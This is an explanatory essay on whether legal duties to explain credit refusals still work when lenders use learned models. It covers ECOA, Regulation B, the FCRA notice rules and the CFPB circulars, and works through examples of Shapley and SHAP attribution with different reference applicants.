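# Do duties to explain automated decisions work when the decision comes from a learned model?

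## Written rules, scorecards and learned models: what there is to explain

A duty to explain legally requires an institution to tell a person why it decided against them. In the US, people refused credit have been entitled to a statement of reasons since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. Public bodies that pay or withhold benefits often must give reasons too, under their countries' administrative law.

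Most of these duties took shape when lenders decided applications using a loan officer, a written rule or a table of points. Lenders now also use learned models, which are decision or scoring systems whose logic was fitted to data by an algorithm rather than written by a person. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that European bank supervisors held with 13 banks already using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. For credit scoring, the banks mainly used models built from decision trees, and a few seemed to lack a full understanding of how some of their models produce results. In most cases the model supports a human decision, although banks sometimes automate small retail loans, according to an annex from the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025). The sample of 13 banks is small, and the supervisors warn against generalising from it.

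### One refused applicant under three systems

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. She earns $28,000 a year, has held credit for two years, uses 85 percent of her card limits and has never missed a payment. The lender refuses her. The explanation it can give her depends on how it reached the decision.

Suppose the lender has a written rule against lending to anyone who earns less than $30,000. It can fully explain a refusal by telling an applicant that her income is $28,000 and the minimum is $30,000. She can check the income figure against her payslips, and she knows that another $2,000 would have met the minimum. Anyone who thinks the minimum is unfair knows exactly what to challenge. A rule this plain can still be bad or unlawful, as Australia's Robodebt scheme for welfare debts was, but its defects are visible in the text of the rule.

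A scorecard is a credit model that gives points for each characteristic separately and adds them up. The lender compares the total with a pass mark. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), guidance from a US bank regulator, describes banks setting pass marks according to how much risk they will accept. In this example, the pass mark is 95. To find out where the woman fell short, the lender also needs a reference applicant, which is an approved or average record to compare with hers.

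| Characteristic | Her record | Her points | Reference record | Reference points | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 85% | 15 | 25% | 40 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 2 years | 20 | 8 years | 30 | 10 |
| Missed payments | none | 40 | none | 40 | 0 |
| Total | | 75 | | 110 | 35 |

She has 75 points and needed 95. She lost 25 points to the reference applicant on card use, 10 on the length of her history and none on missed payments, which accounts for the whole 35-point gap between them. The lender can therefore find its reasons by subtraction, with heavy card use first and a short history second. It can also work out what would have helped. The reference applicant's card use would have raised her score to 100 and got her the loan, but she would still have been refused with the longer history alone, which would have raised it only to 85.

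The subtraction works because the model adds separate points for each characteristic. Her score is p₁(x₁) + p₂(x₂) + p₃(x₃), where each p is the column of points for one characteristic and each x is her entry under it. If r stands for the reference applicant's entries, the loss on card use is p₁(r₁) − p₁(x₁), which doesn't depend on credit history or missed payments. Real scorecards have the same form. The scorecard in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) starts everyone at 385 points. It subtracts 13 points for card and similar balances above 59.4 percent of the limit and adds 8 for balances of 26.3 percent or less. Moving from the worst band to the best therefore adds 21 points to any applicant's score, whatever else is in the file.

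Scorecards were less transparent than they can be made to sound. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, recall two examples from a 1980 article by Winnie Taylor, who studied how lenders were meeting the new duty. Taylor imagined a card with eight characteristics and an applicant who falls one point short of the passing score. All eight are then reasons for the refusal, since a small gain on any of them would have reversed it. Taylor also found a real system that gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months. The score fell to 30 after six months and to 27 after a year and a half, and did not return to 39 until seven and a half years. A refused applicant who read "length of residence" in a letter could hardly have guessed whether they had stayed too long or not long enough. Still, each of those points belonged to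 one characteristic, and a clerk with the table could have answered any follow-up question.

In a learned model, the effect of one characteristic can depend on another. Gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model most relevant to credit, consist of many small decision trees, often hundreds. The algorithm fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree sorts applicants by a few splits, for instance card use above 60 percent and then history under three years, and moves the score up or down a little. The split on history may apply only to applicants with heavy card use, so a short history can affect their scores differently from those of other applicants. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) contrasts this with a conventional scorecard, which gives 85 percent card use the same value in a fifteen-year file with no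 late payments as in a two-year file with recent late payments. Boosted trees can give it different values, as a good credit analyst might well do. This flexibility is a large part of their appeal to lenders.

### When the lost points belong to a pair

A learned model with one such interaction might also give the same woman a score of 75 and the reference applicant 110. In this model, heavy card use alone takes 5 points off the score, a short history alone takes off 5, and having both takes off a further 25.

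The gap is still 35, but subtraction no longer yields the reasons. If she lowers her card use first, she recovers 30 points, the 5 for card use alone plus the joint 25, and lengthening her history then recovers the last 5. In the reverse order, history accounts for 30 and card use for 5. Both orders are valid. The 25 points come from the combination, and nothing in the model determines how to divide them between the two characteristics, so someone has to adopt a convention. One is Shapley attribution, which researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for refusals in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). It averages over the orders and would give each characteristic 17.5 points here.

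Interactions between factors can also hide their effects. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, repairing only one leaves the penalty in place, so an analyst who tests the factors one at a time will blame neither.

If the model combined only one pair of characteristics, the lender could write "heavy card use on a short credit history", and that would be a good reason. But twenty characteristics make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples. A boosted model may use many of these, and a letter to an applicant has room for only a handful of reasons.

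The choice of reference applicant also matters, as it does with a scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue debt) and was using 53 percent of the available credit. When they compared this applicant with a broad group of applicants who had only just passed, the delinquency accounted for the largest part of the gap. They then kept the file and model the same but used passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, whose average card use was 27 percent, and card debt became the largest factor.

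### Three things people call opacity

Complaints about opaque systems run together several different problems. Selbst and Barocas, extending a classification by Jenna Burrell, pull them apart.

Secrecy is the most familiar obstacle to explanation. The lender knows the reason for its decision but withholds it, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to keep applicants from gaming the criteria. Secrecy has little to do with technology, since a lender can hide an income threshold as easily as a neural network, and the lender can end it by disclosing the reason. Another obstacle is lack of technical knowledge. An applicant without it cannot read the source code even if the lender hands it over, but an expert can read it on the applicant's behalf.

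Neither remedy addresses complexity, which Selbst and Barocas call inscrutability, where rules are so numerous and interdependent that no one can understand them. Their test, borrowed from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether a person can run the model in their head and predict how changing an input would change the output. That becomes harder when there are many variables and when their effects are not proportional, reverse direction or jump. Even with complete access and all the necessary training, the developer of such a model cannot give a short, true description of it. But the developer can compute the score of any applicant, real or invented, as often as they like, and every technique for explaining learned models depends on that.

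I think this is the change that matters most for the law. A duty to give reasons was originally mainly a remedy for secrecy, because the lender knew its reasons and had to disclose them. A lender that uses a learned model may have to find out the reasons before it can disclose them.

The lender has two ways to find out. It can choose an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can read its reasons from the model itself, as with the scorecard above. Or it can keep the complex model and rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method calculates after the fact because nobody can read the model directly. A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model did for that person. Shanklin and colleagues argue that even this standard is incomplete until someone settles what the explanation claims. "Heavy card use"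 in a letter might mean that card use lost the applicant points, or that lower card use would have won her the loan. A counterfactual explanation makes the second kind of claim explicit by stating what would have had to be different in a person's data for the decision to change.

Selbst and Barocas also point out that a model may be easy to read and still rely on a statistical relationship that makes no sense to anybody. An explanation can then describe the relationship accurately without giving anyone grounds to judge whether a lender should use it.

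### What an explanation is for

The Senate committee behind the 1976 amendment expected three benefits from requiring lenders to explain their decisions. Lenders would be more reluctant to discriminate, applicants could correct mistakes in their records, and applicants could learn where their credit fell short and improve it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the committee's report at length in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983). *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) calls the third benefit recourse, meaning a person's practical ability to obtain a better decision by changing something within their control.

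In *Fischl*, Terry Fischl applied for $12,000 of credit to buy a BMW, and the finance company refused him with a form letter that gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient". Its staff had actually objected that his credit history was short and showed no monthly payments as large as those on the new loan. His credit report also contained errors: it listed one of his two current jobs as a past one, and an account in good standing as an inquiry. The court held that the letter left him unable to improve his application, correct the record or guard against discrimination. A human supervisor had made the decision by judgement, without a scoring system, so uninformative explanations predate learned models.

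More often, an explanation serves one purpose but fails another. Cheon and colleagues examined a refusal by a gradient-boosted model trained on a public credit dataset. The four characteristics that a standard attribution method ranked highest were either beyond the person's control, such as age, or could not have reversed the refusal on their own, such as credit utilisation. Changes to monthly income or the number of credit lines could have reversed it, but neither was on the list. The list may have fairly described what weighed on the score, but it was useless as advice.

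Error correction can fail in much the same way. Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which a short credit history and heavy card use together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 units, though neither does so alone. Past delinquency adds 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley attribution assigns 2 units each to the short history and the card use, so a letter with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the card-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either item in the letter. If that figure was a reporting error, nothing in the letter would prompt the applicant to check it. The invented example doesn't show how often this happens, but a single interaction is enough to cause it.

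To expose discrimination, a lender would have to name the factors that an applicant cannot change, but a counterfactual explanation usually picks out whatever would be easiest to change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that it could therefore conceal a decision based largely on race and leave the applicant believing that the outcome had been within her control. Even if the lender did name those factors, the letter would cover only her own case, so it could not reveal a pattern of refusals across a group.

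### The test for an old duty

The US duty is technology-neutral, meaning that it is stated without reference to the technology used to make the decision. The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the detailed regulations, interpreted the duty in 1983 as applying equally to loan officers' judgement and to credit scoring systems. The duty has remained in force through several changes of method since then, and Shanklin and colleagues note that a 2026 revision of the credit rules kept the notice requirement.

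Scholars dispute whether a duty to explain still does any good. Knight (2024) finds it hard to see how existing law can achieve its goals when a decision draws on a vast and shifting set of factors, some with no intuitive link to creditworthiness. Babic and Cohen (2024) go further and challenge the growing consensus that AI must be explainable. They argue that before the law demands an explanation, it should be able to guide a person's actions, reveal the actual reasons for a decision and support a legal judgement about it, which the prevailing methods often cannot do. Selbst and Barocas are less sweeping, but also expect that a lender could satisfy the letter of the law with explanations of limited practical use.

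Compliance is therefore too weak a test. A duty works if it still achieves its purpose when the decision comes from a learned model. These duties are meant to help the applicant find errors in her file, show her what she could do to get a different answer, and expose any forbidden ground for the decision. Their results should be compared with what people actually got from loan officers and scorecards, which in Fischl's case was four words on a form.

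## What a US lender must tell a refused applicant

Two US statutes require a lender to explain a refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles the applicant to the lender's reasons, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires additional disclosures if the lender relied on a credit report. Regulation B sets out the ECOA duty in detail. Its official interpretation is a series of numbered comments on how lenders should apply it. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the regulation, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over responsibility for it in 2011.

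### From the decision to the letter

A lender owes an explanation once it has taken "adverse action", which covers refusing credit in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested, closing an account or worsening its terms, and refusing a request for a higher limit. *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* (Ammermann, 2013) sets out the exceptions for banks. For example, no notice is due if the applicant accepts a counteroffer, if the lender acts because the account is in default, or if a change affects substantially all accounts of the same class. A bank must therefore give its reasons when its model picks out particular cardholders for a lower limit, but not when it cuts every cardholder's limit.

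An inquiry can count as an application. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the part of the official interpretation on notices, gives the example of a lender that reviews a person's details and tells her it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy. The lender has denied an application, even if she only asked whether she might qualify. An online tool that screens people before they formally apply could trigger the duty to send a notice in the same way.

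The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving all the information it normally considers. It must also give notice within 30 days of acting against an existing account, and within 90 days of making a counteroffer that the applicant does not accept.

The adverse action notice must state what the lender did, name its federal regulator and say that the law forbids credit discrimination. The lender can either give its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she has a right to them and whom to ask. If she asks, the lender must supply them within 30 days. Businesses with revenues above $1 million get reasons only if they ask in writing within 60 days. Some applicants therefore never learn why they were refused because they didn't ask.

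The FCRA duties apply when the lender based its decision even partly on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors. If a credit score played any part, the notice must also give the score, the range of possible scores, the date, the supplier and the "key factors" that hurt the score. The notice must list these factors in order of their effect on the score, with a maximum of four, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. Lenders usually buy their scores, so they may pass on the factors that the agency lists. The FCRA also covers employers, landlords and insurers who act on such reports.

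An applicant may receive two lists, and they can differ. The key factors explain the credit score, while the ECOA reasons explain the lender's decision, which may have depended on her income or job. According to the CFPB's comments, a lender cannot satisfy ECOA's requirement to give reasons by listing the key factors or merely saying that it consulted a credit report. This matters when a learned model uses a purchased credit score as one of many inputs, because the factors that lowered the score do not explain the model's output.

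### The rules on reasons

Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific and to indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the decision. A lender cannot just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. All other requirements for the content of the reasons come from nine comments on section 1002.9(b)(2).

Under comment 2, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Under comment 4, a lender that uses a scoring system may list only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose such a factor (the comment's example is "age of automobile") even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

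Comment 1 sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. This can conflict with comment 4. On a short scorecard, a few factors usually account for most of the lost points. But if a model spreads a 35-point gap evenly over twenty factors, any four of them explain only 7 points. A lender that lists four leaves out sixteen others that counted just as much. Neither the regulation nor the comments define "principal", so it is hard to say whether a letter listing only four is complete.

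Under Comment 3, a lender need not say how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Taylor's 1980 scorecard showed how little an applicant can learn from "length of residence" alone. Learned models make this problem worse because the same entry can help one person and hurt another. If the purpose is to show people how to improve, the rule was undermining it long before machine learning by letting lenders leave this information out, and it still lets them do so.

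Other comments deal with decisions that mix people and scoring systems. If a loan officer decides by judgement, the reasons must come from what that officer actually reviewed (comment 6). Comment 7 covers lenders that use both a score and an officer's review. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but the officer refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If her score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact (comment 8).

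These rules carry over to learned models fairly well, but a complication arises when an officer refuses an applicant mainly because of a model's score. Although the officer reviewed the score, a low score is not an acceptable reason under the regulation, so the lender still has to find out what lowered it.

### Where the rules assume a scorecard

Comment 5 deals with how a lender selects the reasons from a scoring system, and it describes two acceptable methods. Both look for the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. In one method, the average is taken over applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. In the other, it is taken over all applicants. In the notation used earlier for scorecards, where p gives the points for a characteristic and x is the applicant's entry, the shortfall on factor j is

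shortfall on j = (average of pⱼ over the comparison group) − pⱼ(xⱼ)

The woman refused earlier with 75 points against a pass mark of 95 can serve again, with invented averages for the two groups.

| Characteristic | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 15 | 33 | 18 | 22 | 7 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 25 | 5 | 29 | 9 |
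| Missed payments | 40 | 38 | −2 | 31 | −9 |
| Total | 75 | 96 | 21 | 82 | 7 |

Her main problem is heavy card use if she is compared with people who barely passed, and her short history if she is compared with everyone who applied. Under the comment, the lender may give either answer. On a scorecard with only three characteristics, the two methods just rank the reasons differently, but on one with fifteen they could produce different sets of four reasons. So even for scorecards, the law has always accepted any answer that comes from a defensible method.

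The formula needs a pⱼ, a separate score for each factor. A scorecard is built from such scores, but a learned model with interactions does not have them. With such a model, a lender can still use the pass mark and the comparison groups, because it can find the applicants who barely passed and average their total scores. But it cannot read off how many points each of them earned for card use.

Comment 5 also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either example. A lender with a scorecard can check this by running its own method and an example method and comparing the results. A lender with a boosted-tree model cannot run the example methods, so it cannot show that its results resemble what they would have given. The best it can do is pick a method that agrees with comment 5 on additive models and extend it. Shapley attribution qualifies, because changing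 a scorecard's factors in any order gives the same shortfalls. Several simpler methods also qualify. All these methods agree on scorecards, but they can disagree on models with interactions, for which comment 5 gives no answer.

The assumption dates from when the rules were written. Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop discrimination by sex and marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion, age and other grounds, along with the right to reasons. The Federal Reserve Board addressed how to select those reasons in a 1982 interpretation. When it republished Regulation B in 1985, it issued a commentary that incorporated its existing interpretations, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over a later change. The CFPB made only technical changes when it took over the regulation in 2011. Comment 5 therefore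 fits the statistical scoring of the early 1980s, while the general requirements around it would fit almost any way of making credit decisions.

### Two circulars on complex algorithms

In May 2022 the CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The duty applies to every credit decision, whatever the technology, and a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. A lender therefore may not use a learned model if doing so prevents it from giving accurate reasons.

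That conclusion turns a disclosure rule into a limit on the choice of model. How strict the limit is depends on what counts as accurate, which the CFPB addressed only in a footnote to the circular. It noted that post-hoc explanations approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The CFPB named no test or acceptable margin of error, so a lender might not be able to tell from the circular whether its own method passes.

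The second circular, 2023-03, came out in September 2023 and later appeared in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. It covered the checklist of common reasons for refusal in Regulation B's sample forms. A lender may use the checklist only if the reasons on it are specific and are the ones that actually led to the refusal. Otherwise it must change the form or write in its own reasons. Most of this repeated existing rules, since the regulation already barred lenders from ticking whichever box came closest.

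The CFPB thought that if an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender regarded profession as a guide to future income. It also thought that if a lender cuts a credit line because of where a customer shops, the lender would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or the kind of goods, not just "purchasing history". The CFPB reasoned that people don't expect such data to affect their credit, so a vague reason wouldn't tell them what happened.

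The circular cited a 2008 lawsuit in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, accused the lender CompuCredit of limiting credit lines partly because customers had used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

These examples are in some tension with comment 3, which expressly allows "length of residence". A lender could argue that "purchasing history" is no vaguer. But length of residence is probably the factor itself, even if the lender doesn't say it was too short, while purchasing history is a category containing hundreds of possible factors. The regulation offers some support for that reading, since it says that a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". The finance company in *Fischl* used almost exactly the second phrase.

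### What binds lenders after the withdrawal

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave only general reasons. It now wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It also had less use for guidance because it was cutting back enforcement, and it saw no sufficient reason to protect anyone who had relied on the documents. The agency did not criticize what either circular said about algorithms, and it said it might reissue some of the guidance after review.

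Lenders have the same legal duty as before. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that publishes manuals for consumer lawyers, pointed out that the statutes, the regulations and their official interpretations remained in place. NCLC (2025) also argued that lawyers can keep using the reasoning in withdrawn guidance, since courts weigh such documents by how persuasive they are. NCLC has an interest in that view, but the circulars were never binding. The CFPB had described them as general statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements on outside parties.

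A lender must therefore still give specific, principal reasons that accurately describe what it scored. The regulation has no exception for complex models. The CFPB's statement that lenders must validate post-hoc explanations is gone, and so is its view of how much detail a lender should give when it uses unusual data. Lenders using learned models most needed answers on those two points, and the older text addresses them only in general terms.

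The change in enforcement may matter more. The CFPB announced that it would limit its enforcement to areas where a statute requires it, and that it would not prioritise action against companies for departing from withdrawn guidance. It noted that other agencies have overlapping powers, including the FTC, the Department of Justice, the bank regulators and the states. Applicants can also sue under ECOA, and now have five years to do so, up from two, according to the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011).

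Examiners were finding faulty notices long before learned models were common. Ammermann reported in 2013 that violations involving the content of notices often included inaccurate, ambiguous or confusing statements of the main reasons. Inaccuracy is harder to detect than vagueness, because someone has to compare the letter with the decision rather than just read it. In *Fischl* the court could compare the form letter with the objections that the company's staff had actually raised. A person refused by a learned model would first need grounds to suspect that the letter was wrong, and then access to the model, the comparison group and the method of selecting reasons.

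### The notice without the effects test

Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory alternative existed. The CFPB removed the test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives the agency's two reasons. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and the CFPB reads those words as covering how a lender treats people but not the effects of its practices. The agency also feared that liability for effects would push lenders to balance applicants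 by race, which could be unconstitutional.

The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It did not change the notice duty, and the CFPB's web page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists notification of adverse action among its topics.

Two groups of plaintiffs have asked courts to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three others sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They argue that Congress wrote ECOA with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) in mind, an employment case in which the Supreme Court had read the words "on the basis of" to cover effects. They also argue that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second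 suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, NCLC, 2026). The litigation was ongoing at that point, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

If the rule stands, the adverse action notice becomes more important as evidence. The new official comment still forbids a neutral criterion that works as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic, but only if the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that ground. To challenge such a criterion, an applicant must first know that it exists. A letter saying that she lost points for shopping at a particular kind of store might lead her to ask why that should matter, but one that says "purchasing history" would not. The CFPB asked for the more detailed kind of explanation in 2023 and has since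 withdrawn the request, although that detail would be more useful now.

Still, the notice is a poor substitute for the effects test. The Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments called it "a strong and necessary adjunct" to the ban on discrimination, and it can do little more than supplement that ban. The committee hoped the notice would deter discrimination, which makes sense for a loan officer who knows that the real reason is the applicant's race and would have to invent another. But a developer can fit a model to past lending data and reproduce old disparities without knowing it, as the National Fair Housing Alliance warns. Every letter from that model could accurately list card use and length of credit history as reasons, and nobody involved would have to invent one.

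No one can detect such a pattern from a single letter. Pooled data on reasons for refusal would help, but a separate CFPB rule of 1 May 2026 removed the requirement for lenders to report those data for small-business loans.

Lenders still have reason to look for such patterns themselves. Greenberg Traurig notes that New York and Illinois have their own fair lending laws, which courts and state agencies have read as allowing claims over discriminatory effects. Private plaintiffs can also argue that ECOA covers effects, even if the CFPB disagrees, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision means courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. But some lenders may already be testing less. Two plaintiffs in the Washington case, both consultancies that check credit models for discrimination, say they have lost work as lenders adjusted to the new rule.

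## Calculating the reasons for a refusal from a learned model

Lenders cannot use comment 5's subtraction on a learned model with interactions. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, by Vijayan Nair and five colleagues at Wells Fargo, offers a replacement. Shanklin and colleagues chose it for their case study because other proposed tools come with less detail about how they work. In outline, the lender does five things:

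1. It groups the model's inputs into factors that a letter could name, such as missed payments.
2. It chooses a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
3. It divides the difference between the two scores among the factors.
4. It ranks the factors by their shares.
5. It puts the top few into words.

The division in step 3 follows a formula and has an exact answer. The rest requires judgement, so two lenders can produce different letters from the same model and the same file.

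### Dividing the score difference

The Wells Fargo method is for models that predict the risk of default, so a high score counts against the applicant, unlike on a scorecard. The score f is normally the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment. If x stands for the refused applicant's entries and r for the reference applicant's, the lender has to explain the gap f(x) − f(r).

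Nair and colleagues divide this gap among the factors using baseline Shapley attribution, a method that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) proposed for models in general in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The lender starts with the reference record and replaces its entries with the applicant's, one factor at a time. After each replacement, it runs the model again and credits the change in score to the factor just replaced. When factors interact, the credit depends on the order of replacement, so the lender averages each factor's credit over every possible order.

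With two factors there are only two orders, and the share of factor 1 is

½ [f(x₁, r₂) − f(r₁, r₂)] + ½ [f(x₁, x₂) − f(r₁, x₂)]

The left bracket is the effect of replacing factor 1 while factor 2 still has the reference value. The right bracket is its effect once factor 2 has the applicant's value. With m factors, the share of factor k is

Σ w(S) × [f(x on S and k, r elsewhere) − f(x on S, r elsewhere)], where w(S) = |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!

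The sum runs over every set S of factors that does not include k, and |S| is the number of factors in the set. The weight w(S) is the proportion of orders in which exactly those factors come before k. (The paper's version for credit refusals omits the "− 1" in the weight. This must be a misprint, because the weights would then add up to more than one.)

The shares always add up to the gap. A factor's share is zero if the model does not use it, or if the applicant and the reference have the same entry for it. The lender must run the model on every mixture of the two records, which means 1,024 runs for ten factors and about a million for twenty. Nair and colleagues still consider twenty factors manageable.

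Suppose a model has only two inputs, a for a short credit history and b for heavy card use, each equal to 1 if the applicant has the problem and 0 if not. The risk score is

f = 0.5a + 1.0b + 1.5ab

and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 1.2. An applicant with both problems scores 3.0. The lender compares her with a reference applicant who has neither and scores 0.

| Order of replacement | Credited to a | Credited to b |
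|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| b, then a | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.75 |

The method ranks heavy card use as the leading reason. It adds half of the joint penalty of 1.5 to each factor's own effect.

### SHAP and the average applicant

The best-known Shapley method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017. It averages over orders in the same way, but starts from a population instead of one chosen record. It therefore divides the gap between the applicant's score and the population's average score. The population a lender uses may include many people it refused.

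At the intermediate steps, some factors have the applicant's values and the rest need filling in. Marginal SHAP fills them in with values from the whole population, while conditional SHAP uses values only from people who match the applicant on the factors already set. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for calculating SHAP, points out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional form. But *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) says the widely used Kernel SHAP algorithm is marginal by default.

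The two can disagree about the same person. Say the lender's population is ten applicants, of whom five have neither problem, two have only heavy card use, one has only a short history and two have both. Their average score is 0.85, which leaves a gap of 2.15. Now set a to 1 and leave b open. Four of the ten have heavy card use, so marginal SHAP gives an expected score of 0.4 × 3.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5. Conditional SHAP looks up the three people who really have a short history. Two of them also have heavy card use, and their average score is 2.17. Carrying both calculations through gives these shares:

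| Comparison | Gap | Share of a | Share of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference with neither problem | 3.00 | 1.250 | 1.750 |
| Population, marginal SHAP | 2.15 | 1.025 | 1.125 |
| Population, conditional SHAP | 2.15 | 1.158 | 0.992 |

Conditional SHAP ranks the short history first because people with a short history in this population also tend to use their cards heavily, so it attributes some of the effect of heavy card use to the short history.

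Sundararajan and Najmi show that conditional SHAP can even credit an input that the model never uses. In their example, the output is the square of one input and doesn't depend on a second. The person's value on each input is unique in the data, so either value identifies the record, and conditional SHAP gives the two inputs equal credit. It also gave some credit to unused inputs in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available. A US lender could hardly send out a list of reasons that included unused inputs, because its reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored.

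Marginal SHAP does not have this defect, and it is closely related to the Wells Fargo method. Its result equals the average of the baseline Shapley results computed with each member of the background population as the reference. A lender that uses barely approved applicants as the background population is therefore doing baseline Shapley attribution with many references. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that changing the background population changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. If a lender refreshes its background data every quarter, the reasons it gives could change even though the model has not.

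### Choosing the reference applicant

In the two-input example, an applicant with heavy card use and a long history scores 1.0, so the lender approves her, and she can also serve as the reference. She and the refused applicant both use their cards heavily, so b gets none of the gap of 2.0 and the short history gets all of it. The leading reason changes from card use to history, even though the refused applicant and the model are the same.

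When the reference applicant has a long history, the refused applicant's share for a is 0.5 + 0.75 × (1 + r_b), where r_b is the reference's entry for card use. Half of the joint penalty goes to a if r_b is 0, and all of it does if r_b is 1. If the reference is instead an approved applicant with a short history and light card use, the entire gap goes to b.

Each answer is correct for its own comparison. If the refused woman is compared with someone who has a clean record, her card use is the bigger problem. But the lender approves some people who use their cards just as heavily, and she differs from them in having a short history.

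Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open, saying that any approved one will work with their formula. Lenders commonly use a record with the best or nearly the best value on every input. Nair and colleagues suggest that percentiles such as the median would be more reasonable. They also consider the point on the approval line nearest to the applicant, which would show her the smallest change that gets her approved. That point differs from person to person, which makes it harder to explain to many customers, and it depends on a line that the lender has only estimated from data. Their illustration uses the 75th percentile of each input. The resulting record had a 1.6 percent predicted chance of default, far below their cut-off of 25 percent.

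Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line. The letter has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and comment 5's first example also uses people who barely passed. A reference far inside the approved region brings in shortcomings that she could have kept and still got the loan. This argument is persuasive but incomplete, because many different records lie close to the line. In the two-input example, it favours the reference with heavy card use, who scores 1.0 against a limit of 1.2. Using that reference removes card use from the reasons altogether.

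Modarres, Louie and colleagues, at Capital One and Columbia University, had noticed the problem some years earlier. In *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018), they trained a neural network on home equity credit applications and explained its predictions with two other attribution methods that need a reference. Varying the reference could affect an explanation as much as the applicant's own record did. The explanations varied less when the references all lay on the approval line, and even less when the researchers used only the ten nearest to the applicant. They also looked for a natural neutral point but found none. Their model rated both the average applicant and a person with no credit history as high risk. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) likewise finds that data in tables rarely offer a neutral reference.

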